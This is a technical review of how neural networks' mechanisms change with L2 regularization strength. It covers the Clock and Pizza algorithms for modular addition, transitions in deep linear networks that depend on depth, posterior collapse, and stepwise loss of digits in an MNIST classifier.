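Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under this curve. In the network studied most closely, the sum of the rectangles differed from the true integral by only 3 to 5 percent.

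### A dial between two architectures

Zhong and colleagues worked with p = 59 and trained on 80 percent of the 3,481 possible questions. They compared two one-layer transformers. Model A has constant attention, so it combines the two embeddings with the same weights whatever the numbers are. Model B has ordinary learned attention. They defined two metrics to tell the two models' algorithms apart.

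Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the cosine similarity of the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. If the logit depends on the embeddings only through their average, as in the Pizza, the gradients are identical and the metric is 100 percent. Model A scored 99.37 percent and Model B scored 33.36 percent.

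Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the standard deviation of these logits among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is near 0 if the difference determines the logit, as in the Pizza formula, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

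The metrics fit the Pizza better than the Clock. For the exact Clock formula, the cosine similarity of the two gradients is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs, so Model B's 33 percent is some way from a perfect Clock. Distance irrelevance is undefined for a perfect Clock, because every correct answer gets the same logit and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Model B's value of 0.85 must therefore come from variation that the Clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues noticed that Model B's correct logits varied with a + b, and suspected that an imperfect final step was the cause.

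The attention rate runs from 0 to 1 and mixes constant attention with learned attention, so 0 gives Model A's architecture and 1 gives Model B's. In networks of width 128 (the length of the embedding), low rates produced Pizzas and high rates produced Clocks. Across widths from 32 to 512, the boundary between the two was nearly a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks. The explanation in "The Clock and the Pizza" is that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable but does little for attention, which still supplies single numbers as weights. At width 1,024, a Pizza with fully learned attention appeared after several tries (gradient symmetricity 99.5 percent, distance irrelevance 0.156).

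"The Clock and the Pizza" calls the transitions sharp, but its evidence does not rule out a gradual crossover. The paper draws the boundary by logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve to yes-or-no labels and will find a boundary between any two overlapping groups. The labels also depend on the cutoff. The paper gives the typical range of distance irrelevance as 0 to 0.4 for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock, but uses a cutoff of 0.6 for the boundary, so a network at 0.5 is a Clock by the first standard and a Pizza by the second. The paper also describes the change as continuous and suggests that hybrids exist, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

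The map also leaves out most of the networks, because it shows only runs that reached 100 percent accuracy on the held-out questions and whose embeddings formed circles. Among networks with full accuracy, the embeddings formed circles in 34.31 percent of those with one layer, and in 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 percent of those with two, three and four layers. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later study. Their plot of the one-layer networks without the circle requirement was noisier.

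The attention rate is part of the architecture, and weight decay stayed at 2 in every run, so these results don't show the effect of changing β.

### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at groups of neurons instead of the final logits. In each network, they grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and recorded the value entering each neuron's ReLU for all 3,481 input pairs. Each pair is then a point in a space with one axis per neuron in the group. The points would lie on a circle if attention had already added the angles, as the Clock requires, and would fill a disc if it had averaged the embeddings.

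They found a disc under both constant and learned attention, with two directions accounting for more than 99 percent of the variance. Their plots included a Pizza and a Clock from the code that Zhong and colleagues published, and the two discs were nearly identical. The only different shape was a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes up four directions. It came from an architecture without attention that places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them.

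A theorem explains the shapes. It assumes "simple neurons", whose value before the ReLU is

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

If the two phases are equal in every neuron, then writing φ for both gives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) × cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) × sin φ

The two brackets are the same for every neuron and equal twice the coordinates of the midpoint. The group therefore encodes only the midpoint, however many neurons it has, and the points fill a disc. If the phases differ freely, the group encodes cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) separately, which gives the torus. The theorem also requires the two phases to follow the same distribution, which is natural because a + b = b + a. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock's circle cannot occur under these conditions and does not occur naturally in practice.

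The theorem excludes the Clock by assuming that first-layer neurons are simple. A simple neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, whereas the Clock's circle requires cos(w(a + b)), which contains products of the two. No set of simple neurons can produce it, whatever their phases. The argument against the Clock therefore depends on the evidence that first-layer neurons are simple.

That evidence is fairly strong. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, fitted waves to individual neurons and found that replacing neurons with their fits usually left the network's accuracy intact. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, these tests covered a range of learning rates and 12 settings of weight decay, and the simple form always fitted the first layer best. This is some evidence that this feature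 of the mechanism does not switch as regularization strength varies. However, simple neurons can form either a disc or a torus, and the fit alone would not reveal a change from one to the other. In networks with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons also had a term that depends on a + b, which looks like a faint trace of a Clock.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. When a neuron's phases are equal, this pair lies on the line a = b. They compared the distributions of these pairs using a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. The distance between constant and learned attention was 0.03, while the side-by-side architecture was 0.20 from constant attention and 0.17 from learned attention. They trained these networks with Adam and very small L2 penalties (0.000001 for constant attention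 and 0.000025 for learned), whereas Zhong and colleagues had used AdamW, so the downloaded pair of networks tests the original claim more directly.

### What the old metrics measured

When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the two metrics to all four architectures, the two without attention scored at opposite extremes. The one that adds the embeddings had high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, and the one that concatenates them had the reverse. Networks with learned attention spread widely between these extremes and overlapped with those that had constant attention. The researchers infer that the metrics detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal.

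Later results fit this reading. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) used distance irrelevance to check the algorithm in networks that have no attention and receive the two numbers side by side. They found values from 0.976 to 0.990 across the training methods in their main comparison, higher than the original Clock's 0.85. Since these networks cannot use attention to multiply, a high value doesn't show that a network multiplies through attention. It is evidence against a Pizza, which is how Sager and colleagues used it.

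The two kinds of attention still differ. The distance between them was 0.77 in average gradient symmetricity and 0.21 in distance irrelevance, which is measured on the same scale. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the first difference extremely strong, although they describe the two groups as close overall. The disc is consistent with this difference, because it describes the network's values on the 3,481 real inputs, and those values don't determine how the network would respond to a slightly changed embedding.

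Zhong and colleagues also found a difference between the models when they cut the embeddings down to a single circle, a procedure they call circle isolation. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it failed completely at certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4 percent and Model B 100 percent. A shared disc in the first layer does not explain this contrast. The rebuttal makes it hard to maintain that Model B adds angles in its attention layer in the way the Clock diagram shows, but the two models still respond differently to interventions.

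### How abstract a mechanism is

McCracken and colleagues claim that networks are the same in a broader sense, which allows for differences in detail. They compare networks that perform modular addition with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory that breaks one large remainder problem into several small ones. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, although several numbers meet each condition alone.

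Each neuron provides only a rough clue to the answer, because its wave is positive for some candidate answers and negative for others. Combining neurons of several frequencies makes one answer stand out clearly. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the divisor. For a divisor of 59, the bound on this number implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of making the correct answer's logit exceed every other logit by a tenth of the correct logit's value.

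Pizzas and Clocks both fit this template, but McCracken and colleagues say that the circuits underneath could still be very different, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order while storing their data differently. So their result is compatible with the original distinction. With such a general description, we would detect fewer changes in a sweep of β. We would notice if a network stopped using waves altogether, for example by memorizing instead of generalizing, but not if it changed from a Pizza to a Clock.

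Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Whether two networks match depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. If it includes the whole circuit, only identical networks match, and if it includes just the inputs and outputs, any two accurate networks match.

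They also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the algorithms. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If two networks share a mechanism, each network's internal values should be no closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Closeness is measured by how well a linear map turns one set of values into the other. A score of 1 means the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison. They tried the test on transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using four hand-written methods based on sorting and two based on counting. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 with each other on average, while sorting and counting scored 0.01. Sameness was a matter of degree in this test, even though the methods were known exactly.

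A network that nobody designed may have no single correct description to compare with another network's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits can reproduce one network's behaviour, that one circuit can have several interpretations, and that several algorithms can pass the standard causal tests on the same network. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether a mechanism changed, even if neither has made a mistake.

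### Cases that a criterion has to handle

Some differences between networks clearly shouldn't count as differences in mechanism. For example, reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs or the sum of squared weights. Under a criterion that compares weights one by one, the reordered network would wrongly count as using a new mechanism.

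Two networks that use the same method at different frequencies are harder to classify. With p = 59, a Pizza at frequency 3 is weakest for numbers that differ by 10 or 49, and one at frequency 17 is weakest for numbers that differ by 26 or 33, so the two make different mistakes. Relabelling the numbers (multiplying each by a suitable constant and taking the remainder) turns one network into the other without changing the sum of squared weights. If training used every possible question, the two would also have the same training error, so their totals would be equal at every β. With only some of the questions in the training set, the totals are approximately equal. A run could still end up at new frequencies after a tiny change in β, and the weights would jump. A test based on linear maps would probably detect this change too, since waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full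 set of inputs. A measure that does not depend on which frequencies a network uses makes more sense for a sweep of β.

Hybrid networks cause the opposite problem. Suppose a Clock and a Pizza both contribute to a network's logits, and the Clock's share rises from 45 to 55 percent over a short range of β. A classifier with a 50 percent cutoff would report a switch, though little has changed inside the network. It is better to plot the share itself, because an abrupt change would appear as a gap.

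Measuring the share from the logits takes some care, as Yip and colleagues discovered. Their networks had constant attention and should have been Pizzas, yet in their main example the Clock formula fitted the logits better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. The cause was a weaker second wave in each neuron, at twice the main frequency, which adds a correction proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

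This correction helps most where the Pizza is weakest. If it had half the Pizza's strength (an invented figure), the right answer's logits in the four rows of the clock-face table would become 0.50, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.50, instead of falling from 1 to 0. The network would look much more like a Clock, even though its attention layer doesn't add angles.

Zhong and colleagues found a correction of the same form in Model A, but removing it only reduced accuracy from 100 to 99.7 percent. They suspect that weight decay had pruned it during training. They used a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01, although the two set-ups also differ in other ways. If they are right, raising β would gradually make Clock-like logits more Pizza-like, and a cutoff on distance irrelevance would make that gradual change look like a switch. Sweeping β at constant attention would test this directly.

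Fitting the Clock terms first and then seeing how much the Pizza terms add measures the change better than comparing how well each formula fits on its own. Separate fits are a poor measure because the formulas overlap. When Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from each formula, the wrong formula still explained 81 percent of the variance. Adding the Pizza terms after the Clock terms raised the explained share of the variance by 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits and by at most 0.0012 for the trained networks in their main comparison.

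Finally, equally accurate networks can behave differently in unusual conditions. Models A and B both answer every ordinary question correctly and differ only after someone removes circles from their embeddings. Such differences can also arise between networks that use the same algorithm, so they don't prove that the algorithms differ. Sager and colleagues trained networks with Adam and an L2 penalty, and these used about 154 of their 256 first-layer neurons. When they adjusted the training signal to be equally strong for every neuron, the number rose to about 254. The algorithm was the same by all their checks, and accuracy on new questions was similar (99.8 and 97.6 percent). But the networks that used more neurons performed better when neurons were deleted at random, and those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards.

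The penalty was part of the cause. It suppressed neurons with a weak training signal, and scaling each neuron's weight decay to match its signal spread the computation across neurons in the same way. Changing β could therefore alter how a network responds to damage or retraining without changing its algorithm. Those responses need to be tested separately to establish whether findings about one network apply to networks trained at nearby values of β.

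## Why depth decides between smooth and abrupt change in solvable networks

Researchers have to infer a transformer's mechanism from measurements, and two reasonable measurements can disagree. In a deep linear network they can instead calculate the best solution at every β and see exactly where it changes. A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear step, such as ReLU, that normally follows each layer. Every layer just multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so a network with n weight matrices (and n − 1 hidden layers) computes

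output = Wₙ × … × W₂ × W₁ × input

The product of the matrices is a single matrix, so a deep linear network can compute only what linear regression can. But training adjusts the matrices separately, and the L2 penalty applies to each of them rather than to their product. The regularized loss therefore has a complicated landscape, with saddle points and sometimes several minima. *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for studying such networks, which are that rigorous theory for deep nonlinear networks is lacking and that linear ones share some of their training behaviour.

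Linear networks with one, two and three weight matrices can all compute the same functions, as long as the hidden layers are wide enough. Any difference in how their best solutions respond to β must therefore come from the way the penalty acts on the layers.

### From no transition to a jump

Ziyin and Ueda proved that the order of the transition depends on the number of hidden layers.

| Hidden layers | Weight matrices (n) | What happens to the best solution as β rises |
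|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No transition |
| 1 | 2 | Second-order transition |
| 2 or more | 3 or more | First-order transition at some positive β |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Zeroth-order transition at β = 0 |

Their networks have a single output, and the theorems allow for random noise in the hidden neurons, as in the training method called dropout. The transition separates networks that use their input from networks whose weights and output are all zero.

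With one hidden layer, the network stops learning when the regularization strength exceeds the norm of the vector of covariances between the inputs and the target. This threshold doesn't depend on the network's width. Ziyin and Ueda prove that a threshold also exists for networks with two or more hidden layers, but they give no formula for it, and they note that width does matter there. Width matters only through the noise, because when the noise is zero, rescaling the weights removes width from their equations.

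They also trained networks of three depths on the same data. Without hidden layers, the loss curve showed no transition. With one hidden layer, the transition came at a β of about 0.45, close to the predicted value, and just below it the size of the last layer's weights shrank as the square root of the distance to the threshold. With two hidden layers, the transition came at about 0.15, where the penalty term dropped from a clearly positive value to zero.

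### The shape of the penalty

The reason for these differences is easiest to see when every weight matrix is a single number. The network then multiplies its input by an overall weight w, which is the product of n separate weights. Many combinations give the same w, and the penalty favours the one with the smallest sum of squares. For a fixed product, that is the combination in which all n weights have the same size, |w|^(1/n). With two weights, for example, 0.8 × 0.8 and 1 × 0.64 both give 0.64, but the sums of squares are 1.28 and 1.41. The lowest penalty for an overall weight w is therefore

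nβ|w|^(2/n)

The penalty is βw² for n = 1, 2β|w| for n = 2 and 3β|w|^(2/3) for n = 3. Their graphs against w are a parabola, a V and a cusp (a point with infinitely steep sides). The table gives the penalty divided by β.

| Overall weight w | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

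We must compare the penalty with the improvement in fit. Suppose the input has variance 1 and covariance η with the target, where η measures the strength of the signal. The training error is then w² − 2ηw plus the variance of the target, so a small positive w lowers the error by about 2ηw.

The case n = 1 is ridge regression, where the best weight never reaches zero because the penalty near zero is much smaller than the gain. For n = 2, the gain and the penalty are both proportional to w when w is small, so the gain is larger only when β is below η. The best weight is η − β until β reaches η, and zero after that. The corner in the best weight at β = η makes the transition second-order.

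For n = 3 or more, the penalty on a sufficiently small w exceeds the gain, however strong the signal and however small β. The best w is therefore either exactly zero or some distance from zero. It is close to η when β is small and zero when β is very large. Because it cannot take the small values in between, it has to jump to zero as β increases.

If the cusp is the cause, a penalty without one should remove the transition. Ziyin and Ueda tested this by replacing the sum of squares with the size of the whole weight vector raised to the power n + 1, which makes the penalty on a small w proportional to |w|^((n+1)/n). Because that exponent is above 1, the penalty on a small enough w is always less than the gain. In their trained networks, the all-zero phase disappeared, even at very high regularization strengths. Zero was still a saddle point, though, and training took a long time to leave it.

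### Three weight matrices in numbers

For n = 3, let a be the common size of the three weights, so that w = a³. Leaving out the variance of the target, which does not depend on the weights, the total is

a⁶ − 2ηa³ + 3βa²

Ladewig and colleagues derive this expression and solve it. The slope is zero at a = 0 and wherever β = ηa − a⁴. The learned solution is as good as the zero solution when the expression above equals zero. Combining the two conditions gives a³ = η/2, so the switch comes at

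β = (η/2)^(4/3)

and w falls there from η/2 to 0. The learned solution remains a local minimum as long as β = ηa − a⁴ has a solution, and the right-hand side is largest at a³ = η/4. It is therefore metastable up to

β = 3(η/4)^(4/3)

which is 19 percent above the switch for any η. With η = 0.95, the switch is at about 0.371 and the limit at about 0.441. The next table compares the best overall weight for all three depths.

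| β | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 0.1 | 0.864 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| 0.2 | 0.792 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| 0.3 | 0.731 | 0.650 | 0.593 |
| 0.37 | 0.693 | 0.580 | 0.476 |
| 0.38 | 0.688 | 0.570 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.487 | 0 | 0 |

The three columns are hard to tell apart up to β = 0.2. At that point, the network with three weight matrices shows no sign that its weight will drop to zero before β reaches 0.4. If the target has variance 1, the training error jumps from 0.323 to 1 at the drop, and the penalty falls from 0.677 to zero.

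Two other results support these formulas. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classified every point where the slope is zero in a closely related problem. They found local minima that are not global only with three or more matrices. Their condition for the learned solution to vanish reduces to a threshold of 3(η/4)^(4/3) for three matrices with equal regularization strengths. If the strengths differ between layers, only their product matters, so doubling β in one layer and halving it in another does not change the threshold. Ziyin and Ueda's equations also give (η/2)^(4/3) when the noise is zero. For a signal of 0.45, that is 0.137, which fits their rough experimental value of 0.15.

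The zero solution is a local minimum at every β below the switch, but its basin is often tiny. When β is small, the barrier between the two solutions lies at weights of about β/η and is about β³/η² high. At β = 0.001 and η = 0.95, training that starts with all three weights at 0.002 is beyond the barrier and leads to the learned solution. At β = 0.3, the starting weights would have to be above roughly 0.33. This helps explain why the size of the initial weights affected the outcome over a wide range of β in Ziyin and Ueda's experiments. In another experiment, they trained networks with two hidden layers from near zero with added noise. The loss rose slowly at first and then fell steeply, as one would expect if the weights had to climb out of a local minimum. The loss of networks with one hidden layer fell without rising first.

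### What happens at greater depth

For any n, the same algebra gives an overall weight of η(n − 2)/(n − 1) just before the switch. This is zero for n = 2, half the signal for n = 3 and nearly the whole signal in a very deep network. The next table applies the formulas of Ladewig and colleagues to η = 0.95.

| Weight matrices (n) | β at the switch | Overall weight just before the switch | Learned solution stable up to β |
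|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.950 |
| 3 | 0.371 | 0.475 | 0.441 |
| 4 | 0.252 | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.844 | 0.265 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.940 | 0.229 |

Adding layers moves the switch to a β closer to zero and makes the drop larger. It also widens the range of β over which the learned solution is metastable. With 100 matrices, that solution stays locally stable up to about 25 times the β at which it stops being the best. A network that reached it at a low β could keep it through most of a sweep, so the theoretical switching point would be a poor predictor of the sweep's results.

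The zeroth-order transition at infinite depth is the end point of this trend. As n grows, |w|^(2/n) approaches 1 for every w except zero, so the penalty on any nonzero solution approaches nβ, whatever its size. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) makes the same approximation for whole matrices. To leading order, the smallest possible sum of squares is the depth times the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions it uses. At infinite depth, any positive β gives every nonzero solution an infinite penalty, while β = 0 lets the network fit the data, so the best achievable loss jumps at exactly β = 0. This result depends on holding β fixed while adding layers. If β is instead lowered in proportion to 1/n, the switch occurs at nβ = η², and a very deep network keeps a signal only if its square exceeds nβ.

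### Features vanish one at a time

A network with several inputs and outputs can lose part of what it has learned and keep the rest. Any matrix splits into independent directions, each turning one combination of inputs into one combination of outputs with a strength called its singular value. For a network with n weight matrices, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given matrix is n times the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/n, as Wang and Jacot (2023) recount in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*. Each direction therefore has its own penalty curve, which is a parabola, V or cusp depending on n.

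Ladewig and colleagues use this to extend the theory to any number of outputs. They define a feature as a direction in which the inputs predict the outputs, and its strength η as the covariance along that direction. They assume the data are aligned, meaning that the inputs vary independently along these directions. The total then splits into a separate sum for each feature, and the calculation for a single weight applies to each sum. In their main example, three features have strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.30, and all inputs have variance 1.

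| Strength η | n = 2: fades to zero at β | n = 3: best solution drops it at β | n = 3: stays metastable up to β | n = 3: rise in training error at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.371 | 0.441 | 0.68 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.179 | 0.213 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.095 | 0.07 |

As β rises, the best network with three weight matrices uses all three features up to β = 0.080, two up to 0.179, one up to 0.371 and none after that. At each step, it drops the weakest remaining feature. Removing a weaker feature raises the training error less, so the early steps in such a sequence are the easiest to miss. With two weight matrices, the features disappear in the same order, but each one shrinks gradually to zero.

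The order also restricts where training can get stuck. At β = 0.05, a network with three weight matrices has local minima with no features, with the strongest one, with the strongest two and with all three. A network with the strongest and weakest features but not the middle one is at a saddle point, because it can lower its total by gradually swapping the weakest feature for the middle one. Chen and colleagues' classification leads to the same conclusion. So in this model the data determine both the thresholds and which features a network must have if it settles on a given number of them.

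Dang and colleagues proved a similar threshold for classification. They let training choose the outputs of the last hidden layer freely, subject to their own penalty, and placed M linear layers on top of them. When every class has the same number of examples, all classes have the same signal strength, so the best network separates all the classes below the threshold and has only zero weights above it. At the threshold, the two kinds of solution are equally good. Their formula is equivalent to that of Ladewig and colleagues if one counts the M layers and the free outputs as M + 1 factors.

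If the classes differ in size, the strength of each is the square root of its number of examples, and the smallest classes vanish first as β increases. With two linear layers and classes of 30 and 5 examples, the small class vanishes at about 30 percent of the β at which the large one does. A feature can therefore be weak in this sense just because it is rare in the training data.

### Posterior collapse

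The same effect appears in Bayesian models, where it is called posterior collapse. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over unknown quantities, and use data to update it to a posterior. In posterior collapse, the posterior still equals the prior after training, so the model has learned nothing. An L2 penalty is equivalent to giving every weight a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Ziyin and Ueda therefore identify their all-zero phase with posterior collapse and attribute it to competition between the prior and the data.

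Researchers usually encounter posterior collapse in variational autoencoders. These networks compress each example into a few numbers, called latent variables, and then reconstruct the example from them. Training penalizes any difference between the distribution of the latent variables and a prior. In *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, Wang and Ziyin (2022) solved the case in which compression and reconstruction are each a single matrix. They showed that training is then equivalent to fitting a product of two matrices with a penalty on both. A direction in the data survives only if its variance exceeds the weight on the prior penalty times the noise variance assumed for the reconstruction. As that weight increases, directions fade out continuously, starting with the lowest variance, and the collapse is complete when the last one is gone. This matches the case of n = 2.

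Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derived the condition for complete collapse without assuming linearity. They tested it by varying the reconstruction noise in a ReLU network with two hidden layers for compression and two for reconstruction. For artificial data with a largest variance of 1, the theory predicts collapse at a noise variance of 1, and the gap between the latent distribution and the prior did fall to zero there. The abstract describes a discontinuity in this gap, but the fitted curve reaches zero at the threshold, so the jump is in its derivatives.

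The depth rule, which predicts an abrupt collapse for a network with four hidden layers, probably doesn't apply here because the penalty in a variational autoencoder acts on the latent variables and not on the individual weight matrices. Adding layers to such a network therefore doesn't add penalized factors. The order of the transition depends on how many separately penalized quantities multiply together, and in an ordinary network with an L2 penalty that number happens to equal the number of weight matrices.

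### What carries over to other networks

Real networks are nonlinear, but this matters less near zero, where some nonlinear functions, such as tanh, are almost linear. Ziyin and Ueda found the predicted orders in tanh networks with one and two hidden layers. They warned that the theory may not apply to ReLU, which has a corner at zero, but *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) reports that the smallest sum of squared weights for a ReLU network scales with the same power. Doubling the network's output multiplies this sum by 2^(2/n). The improvement in fit is still at most proportional to the output when the output is small, so a ReLU network with three or more weight matrices and no bias terms (constants added to a layer's output) has the same cusp. Its best solution must also jump when it reaches zero.

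That argument covers only the last transition, where the network stops using its input. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise notes that Ziyin and Ueda's results extend to nonlinear networks only near that transition. At lower β, the weights are larger and the nonlinearity matters more. Ladewig and colleagues found that a tanh network closely matched the linear predictions, but they used Gaussian data, for which a linear network is already optimal. On handwritten digits, they found that the linear description failed at low β.

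The assumption of aligned data seems less important. Without it, the features rotate as β changes, so the network gradually shifts to different combinations of inputs between transitions. Ladewig and colleagues show that in networks with one hidden layer, learning still stops exactly where β equals the largest η. They have no exact solution for deeper networks but saw the same pattern in numerical examples. With limited training data, each random training set has slightly different thresholds, so averaging over training sets blurs the transitions.

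Noise is a more serious omission. Wang and Jacot studied networks with more than one hidden layer that fill in the missing entries of a matrix, training on one randomly chosen entry at a time. They prove that, for a small enough β and learning rate, such a network can lose features by chance but has zero probability of regaining them. In the usual picture from statistical physics, by contrast, noise can move a system in either direction and favours the solution with the lower total. Ersoy and Wiesner's networks did suddenly learn their second feature after thousands of passes, but the theorem covers a different task and only sufficiently small learning rates, so both results can be correct.

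Wang and Jacot trained a network with three weight matrices to fill in the missing entry of a two-by-two matrix. With β = 0.1 and a high learning rate, the network dropped from two features to one after about 2,000 steps. They copied the network at various times and continued training the copies at β = 0.001. Only copies made after the drop predicted the missing entry correctly, so the solution at β = 0.001 depended on whether the network had lost a feature before they lowered β. Such drops can be extremely rare. In another experiment, none of five networks with three weight matrices lost a feature within 5,000 steps, while all five with four matrices did.

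A linear network has little mechanism to change, and this is the largest gap between these networks and the question of mechanisms. Its hidden layers can rotate their internal coordinates freely without affecting the output or the penalty, but it cannot switch between a lookup table and a circular calculation, or between a Clock and a Pizza. It can change abruptly only by gaining or losing a feature, which in the cases solved here always changes the training error at the switch. The theory therefore proves that an L2 penalty can make a network's best solution jump when at least three penalized factors multiply together, but it doesn't cover a switch between two algorithms that fit the training data equally well.

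## Sweeps in trained nonlinear networks

As the L2 penalty rises, a deep linear network loses features one at a time, each abruptly. Ersoy and colleagues found a similar cascade in a handwritten-digit classifier, which has no exact solution. This is the clearest case of abrupt change with β outside the solvable models, but the abrupt change is in which digits the network can recognize, which may not be the same as a change in how it recognizes them.

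### A classifier that loses digits in steps

The network learned to classify MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of the digits 0 to 9. It had two hidden layers of 128 units each, with a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped function) in place of ReLU, and 118,282 weights and biases in total. Ersoy and colleagues first trained it without a penalty. They then raised β slightly, continued training from the existing weights until the network converged, and repeated this up to a large β. They used Adam with the penalty included in the loss, so training can settle only where the gradient of the total loss is zero, as with plain gradient descent.

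They marked five large jumps and saw smaller ones when they zoomed in. At each marked jump, the error, the total loss and the weights' distance from zero all changed suddenly, and the network stopped recognizing one or several digits. The error ended at about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, which is the error of a network that gives all ten digits equal probability for every image.

The jumps in the total loss are better evidence than a steep accuracy curve would be, because they show the network leaving metastable solutions.

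The cascade also did not depend on where training started. Three networks with different weights at β = 0 gave error and loss curves that coincided exactly, with jumps at the same weight norms. A learning rate ten times higher gave the same transitions. Ersoy and colleagues conclude that the landscape consists of nested shells around the origin, each with its own level of accuracy. The matching norms also have a simpler explanation. Away from a transition, the slope of the minimum total loss with respect to β determines the sum of squared weights, so any networks that reach the best solution at the same β must have the same norm. Three networks that differed only in the order of their neurons would also have identical curves and norms.

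The paper describes digits as learned or forgotten at each transition, but the experiment only increased β, so it shows only the forgetting. Lowering β again would show whether the digits return in reverse order, and at which values.

### Why the weights jump

Ersoy and colleagues explain the jumps by the shape of the training error before any penalty is added. Suppose that two solutions are both local minima of the total, error plus penalty, at some β. On a straight line from one to the other, the total must rise and then fall, so it curves downward somewhere along the line. The penalty βw² always curves upward, with a second derivative of 2β, so the error must curve downward there by more than 2β. (The paper's formula adds β instead of 2β, which makes no difference to the argument.) In a space of many dimensions, the lowest path between two such minima peaks at a saddle point, from which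 the total falls in some directions and rises in others. The downward-curving stretch is already present in the error without the penalty, and the penalty pushes the network towards it.

The solvable networks show that a downward curve in the error is necessary for a jump but not sufficient. When the signal is 0.95 and the weights are the same size in every layer, the error of a network with three weight matrices curves downward wherever the overall weight is below 0.38. The best solution jumps from 0.475 to zero, skipping this range. With two matrices, the error curves downward below about 0.32, but the best solution moves smoothly through this range to zero because the penalty's upward curve is always stronger there than the error's downward curve.

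This limits what the paper's numerical check can show. Ersoy and colleagues changed the penalty so that it pulled the network towards a point between the weights just before and just after the fourth jump, instead of towards zero. Along the way, they computed the 50 largest eigenvalues of the error's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. A negative eigenvalue means that the error curves downward in some direction. The tenth to forty-ninth eigenvalues stayed near zero, and the fiftieth dropped clearly below zero as the network approached the jump.

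That fits the explanation, but a network in a smooth transition could also show a negative eigenvalue. The decisive test is whether the eigenvalue falls below −2β, and the check covers only one of the five jumps. The paper also gives a formula for the critical β, which is the error's slope toward the origin divided by twice the distance to the origin. Every point where training settles satisfies this formula at its own β, so the formula alone cannot locate a transition.

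Ersoy and colleagues found no jumps when they used the same method to pull fully trained networks towards one another. The weights moved all the way from one solution to another while the error varied by about 1% of its maximum. The weights can therefore change a lot without a jump, even in this network.

### Accuracy regimes

An earlier paper by Ersoy and Wiesner, *Geometry of Learning*, introduced accuracy regimes, regions of the landscape where a network's accuracy stays roughly constant. They trained small sigmoid networks, with 15 units per hidden layer, on 10,000 samples of Gaussian data. As β rose, the network went through one transition when it had one output to predict and two when it had two. The error changed smoothly in networks with one hidden layer and jumped in networks with two hidden layers, as the theory of linear networks predicts. (The paper's abstract reverses these two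 results.) On MNIST, they found the collapse to a trivial network and four further transitions at lower β, which they did not interpret.

They also measured the curvature of the error surface at the network's position and found that it changed abruptly at every transition. With two hidden layers, this is weak evidence that curvature explains the jump, since almost any measurement would change when the weights jump to a new place. The result for one hidden layer is more informative, because the network moves continuously and the curvature still changes at the transition.

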